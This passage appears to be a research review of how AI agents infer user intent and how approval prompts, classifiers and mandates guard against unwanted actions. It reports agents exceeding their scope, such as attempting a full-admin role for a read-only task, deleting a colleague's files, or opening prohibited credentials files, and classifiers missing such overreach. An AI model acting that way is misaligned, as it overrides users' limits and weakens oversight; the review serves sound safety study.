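The researchers then tested the trained assistant on 76 people. Each person did three rounds with it and three with the untrained assistant, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The assistant then wrote a final description, and an image generator turned it into a picture.

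The trained assistant produced closer matches after fewer answers, an average of 2.81 instead of 4.90. Rounds were also shorter, taking 440 seconds instead of 534. But its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267.

The pictures improved modestly. On a computed measure of similarity to the photograph, the assistant's final description scored 0.016 higher than the participant's first prompt with training and 0.0085 higher without. The researchers did not establish whether people were more satisfied with the results.

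Participants could see the photograph throughout, so they could look up the answer whenever the assistant asked about a colour or an object. The study therefore tests only intent that is settled but not fully expressed. The researchers say that preferences which are uncertain or still changing need further experiments.

Within that limit, the study clearly supports Buterin's claim about complexity. Participants could inspect their target for as long as they liked and could earn a bonus. Their first prompts had a median length of 74 words but still left out details that a few good questions could recover. The study doesn't support the claim that users lack access to their own intent, because the target was on the screen.

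### Agents that carry on without asking

An agent that guesses wrong can do more harm than an image generator, for example by deleting a file. Several recent studies test what agents do with incomplete instructions. Most start with a complete task and remove something from it, so they too measure whether the software can recover an answer that already exists. Jo and colleagues criticise such benchmarks for leaving out users who have not made up their minds.

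Incomplete requests cause only some agent failures. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) went through 170 failed runs by hand to find the first error in each from which the agent never recovered. In 39 of these runs, an agent using the older model GPT-4o had failed at customer-service tasks for a shop, and they attributed a third of those failures to missing information about what the user wanted. The share was 19 per cent for an agent that diagnosed faults in cloud services, zero in the other two groups of tasks, and about 12 per cent across all 170 runs. Agents misread their tools' output in about 31 per cent of the runs, and clearer requests would not have prevented those errors.

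Agents also differ in how readily they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and set them office tasks with incomplete instructions at a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through and Claude's 50 per cent. By then an agent may already have taken actions that depended on the answer.

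The largest of these tests, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows that the effect of a gap depends on what is missing. It used 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions on a folder or writing up a sales report. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with tools and information. They marked all 20,160 runs against the complete version of the task.

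| What was unclear | Average effect compared with the complete request |
|---|---|
| The goal | Agents completed the task less often, by 57.2 percentage points |
| The context, such as which data to use | Agents used about 66,600 more tokens (units of text) per run, with no gain in success |
| The constraints, such as which files were off limits | Agents completed the task almost as often (2.1 points less) but kept to the constraints far less often (73.0 points less) |

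An unclear goal tends to cause a visible failure, because the agent leaves the work unfinished or stops to ask. But an agent can violate an unclear constraint without leaving any trace in the finished work. In the folder task, the agent could open a prohibited credentials file and still set the final permissions correctly, so a user who checked only the result would approve it.

The 73-point fall shows how much the agents' good behaviour had depended on clearly stated rules. It is not a fair measure of their judgment, because Huang and colleagues blurred or removed rules in the instructions and then marked the agents against the original rules. A human contractor would have broken some of them too.

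Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, so they estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the score with the average for the same model and harness on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have let agents finish much of the work they left undone but would have prevented few of the constraint violations. This is probably because an agent can tell when it hasn't been given a goal but has no reason to ask about a rule it has never heard of.

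How often agents asked questions, and how much those questions were likely to help, varied more between harnesses than between models, so a developer may be able to get better questions without a better model. Huang and colleagues also advise users to state their constraints explicitly, which helps with the constraints they have thought of. For the others, a harness could require the agent to ask before it opens any file of credentials, even if the user hasn't mentioned such files.

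## Field studies and incidents in which users approve actions

Making an agent ask before it opens a file of credentials helps only if the user's answer is good evidence of what they want. A designer who relies on such a prompt assumes four things when a user clicks "Allow":

- The user read the prompt.
- The user understood it.
- The user could compare the action it describes with what they meant.
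- The description was true.

Phones and browsers have asked users for approval for years, so there is plenty of field evidence on whether users read and understand the requests. Evidence on comparing comes mostly from recent laboratory studies of AI agents. The clearest case of users approving a falsely described action led to a theft of nearly $1.5 billion.

### Permissions on phones

Android phones used to list an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study in which 25 others installed apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5 per cent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. In the laboratory study, the researchers asked people to find a coupon app and didn't mention security.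 Of the 24 who had installed apps before, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten did not know it existed, although they had just passed through the page that displayed it.

People who read the list often misunderstood it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow. An answer counted only if the person ticked every correct option and no wrong ones, but about half of the answers included at least one correct option. Some errors came from the headings. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

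Users also had trouble telling what an app could not do. Of 21 people whose chosen app had no permission to send text messages, 11 thought it could send them. Ruling this out required knowing that Android had a separate permission for texts.

Five of the 25 participants could describe apps they had decided not to install because of the listed permissions, although two of the five understood few or none of the permissions on their own phones. Felt and colleagues suggest that a few knowledgeable users might protect the rest by writing reviews, which most participants read.

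Even someone who understands a permission may not foresee how an app will use it. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. About 75 per cent of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots taken when an app had requested something sensitive. Participants said they would have blocked 35 per cent of these 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. They thought the app didn't need the access in about half of the requests they would have blocked. One participant, for example, could not see why an alarm clock needed their location.

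The system had permission for all of these requests, so the 35 per cent figure is a rare field estimate of how much authorised activity users did not want. It may be too high, because participants could say "block" without finding out whether the app would stop working.

Asking users to approve every request would be impractical, because apps made about 213 requests an hour for the 12 permissions that earlier researchers thought most needed a prompt. If the phone asks only the first time, as iPhones then did, a user might let an app use their location while they are looking at a map and never learn that the app keeps using it in the background.

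Since 2015, Android has shown requests for sensitive permissions while the app is running, and later versions let people allow access only while using the app, or only once. Android phones and iPhones now also show an indicator when an app uses the camera or microphone. These changes give users more context and limit some of the hidden access that Wijesekera and colleagues found. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed a model that would prompt users again only when the circumstances have changed. This would spare users many prompts, but the model would have to infer which changes matter to them.

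### Warnings that people heed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested whether people click through anything that interrupts their task, as the permission studies might suggest. It measured how often Firefox and Chrome users continued to a website after seeing a security warning, using 25.4 million warnings shown in May, June and early July 2013.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
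| Malware (the site may install harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, so the claim that users ignore warnings is too strong. In earlier laboratory studies, people clicked through warnings much more often. In one study, nearly half of participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

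Some users also responded to the details of a warning. Chrome named the fault in the main text of its SSL warning, and people continued past 82 per cent of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57 per cent of those about an expired certificate. Firefox named the fault only in a second window, where it had little effect on whether people continued. But about a fifth of the time, people who opened that window unticked a box that would have made their exception permanent, so they were at least thinking about the choice.

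Extra clicks seemed to deter people less than designers had expected. About 85 per cent of those who reached Firefox's last confirmation window went ahead. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see a warning, and that later steps rarely change that decision.

A later version of Chrome's SSL warning used visual cues to steer people towards the safe option. In a field experiment, it raised the share who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points, but users still didn't understand it well. A prompt can therefore change what people do without informing them. Steering is useful for malware warnings, which are nearly always right, but it would be less useful for an agent's prompts. Users want most of an agent's steps, so steering them towards "No" would cause false blocks.

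### Growing used to prompts

People respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Consistent with this, Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error faster than the rarer ones, and nearly half of those who clicked through an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds. Speed alone doesn't prove inattention, though, because someone who sees the same warning on a familiar site every day may have good reason to dismiss it.

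Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found that people heeded permission warnings much less by the end of three weeks, but that the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. An earlier five-day experiment with brain imaging and eye tracking, reported in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), found that warnings hold people's attention better when their appearance changes.

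According to *The Fog of Warnings*, habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even if people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect is weaker when warnings look different from notifications or require a different response. Adding a harmless pop-up may therefore weaken a safeguard elsewhere on the same device.

Coding agents can ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid the prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The reports all describe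 problems, so they can't show how often automatic approval works well.

Fatigue also makes approvals unreliable for a system to learn from. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the user may just be tired of answering. For example, a user who has approved 30 requests in a row may have stopped reading them, so the approvals are weak evidence that the system can stop asking. They also recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach, which a plain "Deny" button doesn't allow.

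### Comparing an agent's work with what was wanted

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured how often people approve steps they never asked for. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned requests. One group approved or rejected every action, a second had an automated reviewer decide, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

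The standing rules gave the weakest protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. At four rules per person, the group had 35 members, who faced 245 unrequested actions in total. Of these, 148 (about 60 per cent) went ahead, 133 of them with the user's explicit approval. The group that judged every action blocked 20 percentage points more, which implies that about 40 per cent still went ahead.

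Prompt fatigue doesn't easily explain the difference, because people with standing rules saw fewer prompts on average (10.9) than those who judged every action (18). Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risks. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because the researcher assigned the requests and a participant offered something extra may have decided they liked it.

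Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had a clearer standard for what counted as an error. They asked 36 people to produce short Python programs to written requirements, using a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The participants had been told that passing the tests did not guarantee a correct program, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 programs they handed in with the defect.

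In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required tests, but often the wrong one. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of these they saw the evidence and did not realise what it meant.

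This comparison was easier than the one most users face, because the requirements were complete and on the screen, whereas people often give an agent only a goal.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after one with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a task with a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

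Explaining an agent's work doesn't necessarily help users notice its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed.

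In the next study, people used different summaries to judge an agent's finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, they recognised the error 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65 per cent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summaries, but participants' comments suggest a reason for the gap. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked sensible. The researchers then built a new interface around the list. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

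People can do better when something looks out of place. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate people, for instance with hidden terms or default options that cost extra. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

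Constant checking would remove much of the reason for having an agent. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), one participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step, and people were content with fewer confirmations when the agent was accurate. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but users then check least when errors are rare, which makes them less likely to catch the few that occur.

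### Signing something other than what the screen shows

All these checks depend on an accurate account of what the agent has done. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, the agent's log recorded three items added to a restaurant order. The user believed the log, but the basket contained only two. That error was accidental, but a thief can deliberately falsify the description.

Crypto wallets are an attractive target because it is so hard to tell what a request would do. When a user uses a smart contract, the wallet asks them to sign a transaction that contains an address, an amount of ETH and a string of data. The first eight characters of the data identify the contract function to call, and the rest are that function's inputs. For example, a request to let an exchange spend an unlimited amount of one of the user's tokens begins with 095ea7b3. The exchange's address follows,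 padded with zeros, and then the letter f 64 times, which represents the largest number that fits.

A wallet can describe this in words only if it recognises the function and the token. Even then, the function's name may not match what it does, because whoever writes a contract can name a function "claim reward" even if it takes the user's money.

The Ethereum Foundation's *Trillion Dollar Security Project* reports that wallets often show raw data or shortened addresses, and that users routinely approve transactions without understanding them, which is known as blind signing. Different wallets also display the same transaction differently, so users can't learn one reliable set of warning signs. Nobody can reverse a transaction once the network has recorded it.

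In February 2025, thieves exploited this weakness at Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which made the wallet software Bybit used. They then used that access to change the code of Safe's website to behave differently for Bybit's wallet.

On 21 February, Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer from a cold wallet, whose keys they kept offline, to a wallet for everyday business. Several people had to sign it. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, wrote on X that day that all the signers had seen the correct address on what appeared to be Safe's genuine site. But the altered code had sent a different transaction to their signing devices.

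That transaction called a function with the standard name for a token transfer, in a contract that the thieves had written. It also let that contract's code run with the cold wallet's authority. When the transaction ran, the code replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the thieves controlled. They then took about 400,000 ETH and some related tokens, together worth nearly $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

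Bybit's signers intended to make a transfer, checked where it was going and approved it, but the description they approved was false. People in the choice blindness experiments could at least see the swapped photograph, whereas the page Bybit's signers saw showed exactly what they expected.

Requiring several signatures protects against one careless or dishonest employee, but it gave little protection here because all the signers relied on the same altered page. The signing devices received the true transaction, but in a technical form that few people could have compared with a planned transfer. A separate program that translated or simulated the transaction might have exposed the difference, if it did not depend on Safe's website.

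### What an approval rate leaves out

Companies can count how often users click "Allow", but the count does not show how many of those approvals were mistakes. Suppose an agent asks for approval of 1,000 actions, 50 of which the user doesn't want. A user who rejects exactly those 50 approves 95 per cent of the requests. A user who rejects 50 requests at random also approves 95 per cent, but lets through about 47 of the unwanted actions.

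The click-through rate also depends on how often the browser shows a warning. Akhawe and Felt describe a hypothetical user who encounters two websites with faulty certificates, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. Firefox stores the exception and warns about the second site only once, so this user clicks through half of the warnings. Chrome warns on every visit, so the same user clicks through 90 per cent. This difference may explain some of the gap between the browsers in the SSL figures.

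To count mistakes, researchers need to know which actions were unwanted. They can plant errors, as Yan and Dissanayake and colleagues did, but planted errors are probably far more common than real ones. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were unrequested, and four of the six main programs in the coding study were defective. People may be less alert when an agent goes wrong only once in 1,000 steps. But they may also take more care with their own money and files than with a researcher's, so the laboratory figures could be too high or too low.

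Researchers can also ask people afterwards which actions they would have blocked, as Wijesekera and colleagues did. This method can be used in field studies, but people may judge an action by how it turned out, or form a view only because they were asked. Counting complaints would not be a reliable alternative, because most of the participants who handed in a defective program were confident it worked and would have had no reason to complain.

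## How safeguards that rely on intent perform

Users accept most approval prompts, so designers have looked for safeguards that depend less on them. These safeguards use something else in place of the user's answer, and they differ in how much they need to know about the user.

| Design | What it must know about the user |
|---|---|
| Inferring intent from clicks and keystrokes | What the user was trying to do with a series of clicks |
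| Treating a choice as permission | Which item the user picked |
| A model that reviews an agent's steps | Whether the user's words cover the step |
| Judging an answer by what it would enable | Very little, unless the user states a harmful aim |
| A formal specification or signed mandate | Which terms the user agreed to |
| A spending limit, a delay or undo | Nothing about the particular action |

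### Inferring intent from clicks

An operating system's access controls decide which programs may change which files, usually without regard to what the user is doing. Shirley and Evans (2008), in *The User is Not the Enemy*, argued that this wastes useful evidence. For example, someone who opens a letter in a word processor has strongly hinted that the word processor should be allowed to change it.

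Their prototype for Windows logged clicks, keystrokes, dialog boxes and file operations, then searched the log for patterns. If a program displayed a file window and the user selected a file and pressed "Open", the prototype inferred an intention to open that file in that program. A rule turned the intention into a permission:

file_open(file f, program p) grants p permission to write to f

Without such a rule, no program could change an existing file. Other rules let a program write to files that the user saved through it, files installed with it and files it created.

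Shirley and Evans built a prototype that inferred an intention whenever it was one possible explanation of the user's clicks. They did not claim to identify the user's true intent. This lenient standard avoids some false blocks but increases the risk of misses.

A test of the rules ran 28 malware samples for eight minutes each in a virtual machine. The rules would have stopped every harmful write that the prototype recorded, but the prototype did not detect one sample's changes to files. The rules about intent did not help any of the malware. But nobody was using the machine, so there were no clicks to infer intent from. The test therefore provides little evidence about harmful programs that people install deliberately and then use.

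To check for false blocks, Shirley and Evans logged a day of ordinary computer use by two people, which produced 60,541 file operations. They applied the rules to the logs afterwards, so the rules blocked nothing while the two people worked.

| Exceptions to the ban on changing existing files | Operations the policy would have blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 11,050 |
| Files the user opened or saved | 11,034 |
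| Files the program installed or created | 47 |
| All of these | 31 |

Nearly all the improvement came from letting programs change files they had created, which requires no inference about the user. Inferring intent prevented only 16 blocks. Those 16 may have mattered more than most, because they involved documents that people had chosen to work on. Some of the remaining blocks probably occurred because users opened files in ways the prototype did not recognise, such as from the Recent Documents menu.

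In a separate test of 46 harmless programs, 34 caused no false blocks. Eleven caused them only because they contained a copy of Internet Explorer, which updated its own history and cookies. The last program, a spyware scanner, caused them by deleting files. Its user would have wanted the deletions but had not selected the files, so the deletions did not count as permitted under the rules.

### Choosing as permission

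A system has less to infer if a user's choice itself grants the permission. Shirley and Evans credit the researcher Ka-Ping Yee with recognising that ordinary actions can express security decisions. They also describe Polaris, an earlier system that ran Windows programs with few permissions and replaced the usual file window with its own. When a user picked a file in that window, Polaris gave the program access to it.

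Web browsers similarly give a site that needs a photo access only to the one the user picks, not to the rest of the folder. The user would have had to pick a photo anyway, so this adds no prompt to read or ignore. The browser doesn't have to infer why the user wants to share the photo.

Permission by designation still allows mistakes, such as a user picking the wrong photo, and it doesn't control what the site does with the photo afterwards.

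The method is harder to apply to agents, because people use agents partly to avoid identifying the targets themselves. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. When the request named the target, the agents proposed an action outside the permitted scope in 0, 0 and 3 per cent of cases respectively. When the request gave only a range of work tickets, they did so in 38, 63 and 34 per cent of cases.

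Each percentage comes from only 32 requests, but the difference is large. Naming the target nearly eliminated the problem. For a big clean-up, though, a user who had to name every file would already have done much of the work.

### A model that judges what the user authorised

Claude Code's auto mode has a second model decide whether the user authorised a step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. However, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

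In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. A model called a classifier reviews most other steps. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward allowing a step, or the output of the agent's tools, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A quick first stage flags suspicious steps, and a slower second stage uses reasoning to review the flagged steps and allows most of them.

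| Anthropic's test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent figure represents about nine of the 52 actions, so it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also included only actions that an employee had rejected or that somebody had flagged later, so it excluded any overreach that nobody noticed.

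In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's recorded history, although the user had specified only the goal. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

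False blocks cause fairly little disruption in this design. The agent learns why the classifier blocked a step and usually finds another way to continue. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, 500 legitimate steps would produce two false blocks on average. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with 1,053 paid human testers by replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 per cent. Testers became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17 per cent early on but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

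The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also mainly tests whether a reviewer can recognise danger, so auto mode might do less well compared with people when a command is dangerous but the user might have wanted it.

Data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because people chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for risky work.

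### Rules that nobody stated

Yang and colleagues found that the automatic checkers in all three coding products performed much worse. The checkers approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex. They also blocked 10 to 37 per cent of authorised actions.

In one task, the user asks an agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved this. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that, like this one, appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool output.

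Stronger models from the same companies didn't solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give any second-stage verdict, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134. These results fit the minimum-error bound, since a better model can't make up for a missing signal.

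Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the missing rule. One such rule was that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called Alex and to the login component. The researchers then resubmitted the same actions to the same checkers.

| Checker | Misses without the rule | Misses with it | False blocks without the rule | False blocks with it |
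|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures without the rule differ slightly from the earlier ones because the checkers' results can change from run to run. Claude Code's checker ran three times on the same 24 actions and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

A checker also needs facts about the target, such as who owns a file. Yang and colleagues tested this separately with nine models and found that the facts helped only when the rule was also present.

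| Average miss rate | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Checker sees the request and commands | 58% | 9% |
| Checker also sees tool outputs and facts about the targets | 59% | 1% |

A checker needs to know both what limits the user set and who owns the files or jobs a command would affect. The fact that a file belongs to a colleague is a reason to block its deletion only if the user has limited the task to their own files. To apply a similar limit to a command that identifies a job only by number, the checker has to find out whose job it is. Auto mode hides tool outputs from its classifier to protect it from planted instructions, so the classifier loses some of this ownership information.

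The benchmark leaves the scope of its requests ambiguous on purpose, so these miss rates are not estimates for everyday work. The added sentences came from the answer key, so the results with them show how checkers perform when users state their limits perfectly, but real users can state only the limits they have thought of.

### Clear instructions that an agent exceeds

Sometimes the user's intent is clear and the agent still goes beyond it. Anthropic reports an incident from its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role that would have given full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode stopped it. Claude may have misunderstood the role, or picked it because the role was sure to include the necessary access. In either case, the request for read-only access had already ruled out that role, and knowing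 more about the user would not have helped.

To judge the billing request, a safeguard only has to compare the access requested with the access the role gives, which a fixed rule could do without a model. In another case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches from a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, so a safeguard has to work out what "old branches" covers, or ask the user.

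Yang and colleagues had the three agents repeat all 128 tasks with the missing rules stated. Of the original 384 runs, 91 had ended with out-of-scope changes, but in the 384 new runs the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions. On these tasks, at least, the overreach came from missing rules rather than from agents disregarding clear ones.

Even with no cases in 384 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8 per cent. The tasks were also routine, and an agent may behave differently when a rule prevents it from finishing.

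A checker can also detect that an action is probably unauthorised and still approve it. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. With the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. More information about the user's intent would not prevent these approvals, because the checker had already rated the actions as poorly authorised.

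### Judging the answer instead of the purpose

Chatbots also have to deal with requests where the user means what they ask but may have a harmful purpose. OpenAI used to train its models to answer fully if a request seemed benign and refuse if it seemed malicious. In 2025 it replaced this approach with "safe-completions", which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.

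A question about setting off fireworks could come from a display technician or from someone planning an attack, and the wording often doesn't show which. A model trained to judge purpose therefore reacts to how suspicious a request sounds, even though an innocent-sounding version would call for the same information. Having only the options of answering or refusing is also too crude for subjects such as virology, where a general explanation may be harmless and a detailed procedure dangerous.

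With safe-completions, the main question is whether the answer would make it materially easier to do harm. During training, each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer is very helpful but clearly unsafe, with h = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1. A general explanation that refers the technician to the manufacturer's instructions might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, and earn 0.6. Training would favour the general explanation, and the model would not need to decide whether the person asking was really a technician.

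Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completions made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear, but made little difference to safety when it was plainly benign or malicious. Human reviewers, who saw a smaller set of prompts about illicit behaviour, rated 90 per cent of the new version's answers safe and 87 per cent of the old version's. The reviewers found the new version's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old version's in 30 per cent.

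The gains were larger between two released products, GPT-5 and the older o3. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points for requests with an unclear purpose and 10 points for malicious ones. These models differed in many other ways, so the smaller experiment is better evidence about the method. Graders rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers about dangerous biology as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

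The method can produce partial false blocks for honest specialists. The technician, for example, receives a general answer even if they need the details. The method also uses intent when the user reveals it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to others.

Judging an action by its consequences works less well when the problem is that the user didn't agree to it. A small, reversible deletion may do little harm even though the user ruled it out, as with the medium-risk actions that Codex's checker approved.

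OpenAI still wants its models to infer what users mean when carrying out instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced a new version of OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The announcement says the models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

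*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Model Spec's warning about two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases the user did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. The Model Spec therefore treats an instruction as evidence of intent that a model should consider alongside other evidence. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

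This is the distinction that arose with the wedding guest, whose flight an assistant might correctly predict before she had chosen it. The Model Spec sets out aims and doesn't measure performance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the spec.

### What a specification or signature records

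Another way to avoid guessing is to have people agree to exact terms in advance. Investors in the DAO did this in 2016. According to the fund's website, its code set the terms, and no explanation of the code could change them. A flaw in the code then let an attacker withdraw about 3.6 million ETH, far more than the attacker had put in. A safeguard that compared each withdrawal with the agreed terms would have allowed the attacker's withdrawals, because the code that permitted them was the agreement.

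A better specification might have prevented this theft. The rule "Nobody may withdraw more than their share" is easy to state and fairly easy to express formally, and the investors surely wanted it, but nobody had built it into a check. Buterin's longer list of conditions and exceptions shows why adding one such rule would not have captured everything they wanted.

People then argued about how much weight to give the agreement. Those who kept the original ledger held that the code should stand, while those who changed it held that investors had never meant to allow the withdrawals. Both sides could read the same code, but they couldn't settle the dispute by reading it.

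Payment mandates for AI agents, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy, have a similar limitation. Suppose a user who takes a British size 9 signs a mandate for "running shoes, size 9, up to £120", and the agent buys a pair in an American size 9 for £110. The purchase satisfies the mandate, but the user would have rejected it because the shoes are too small.

The signature still shows that someone with the user's key approved these terms and that nobody has altered them since, so a shop can't add a second pair and claim the user agreed. It also prevents the agent from spending £300 under that mandate. But it can't show that the user understood the terms or thought of everything that mattered. At Bybit, for example, valid signatures authorised a transaction that none of the signers meant to make.

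### Checks that fail together

Buterin proposes handling incomplete specifications by acting only when several overlapping checks agree. A language model's prediction of what the user wants can be one of these checks, but should never be the only one. This makes sense because models and fixed rules tend to fail in different ways. A model might flag an odd payment that breaks no rule, while a spending limit still applies if the model is wrong.

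Suppose that two checks each miss 10 per cent of unintended actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action in

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1 per cent of cases. That is a tenfold improvement on either check alone.

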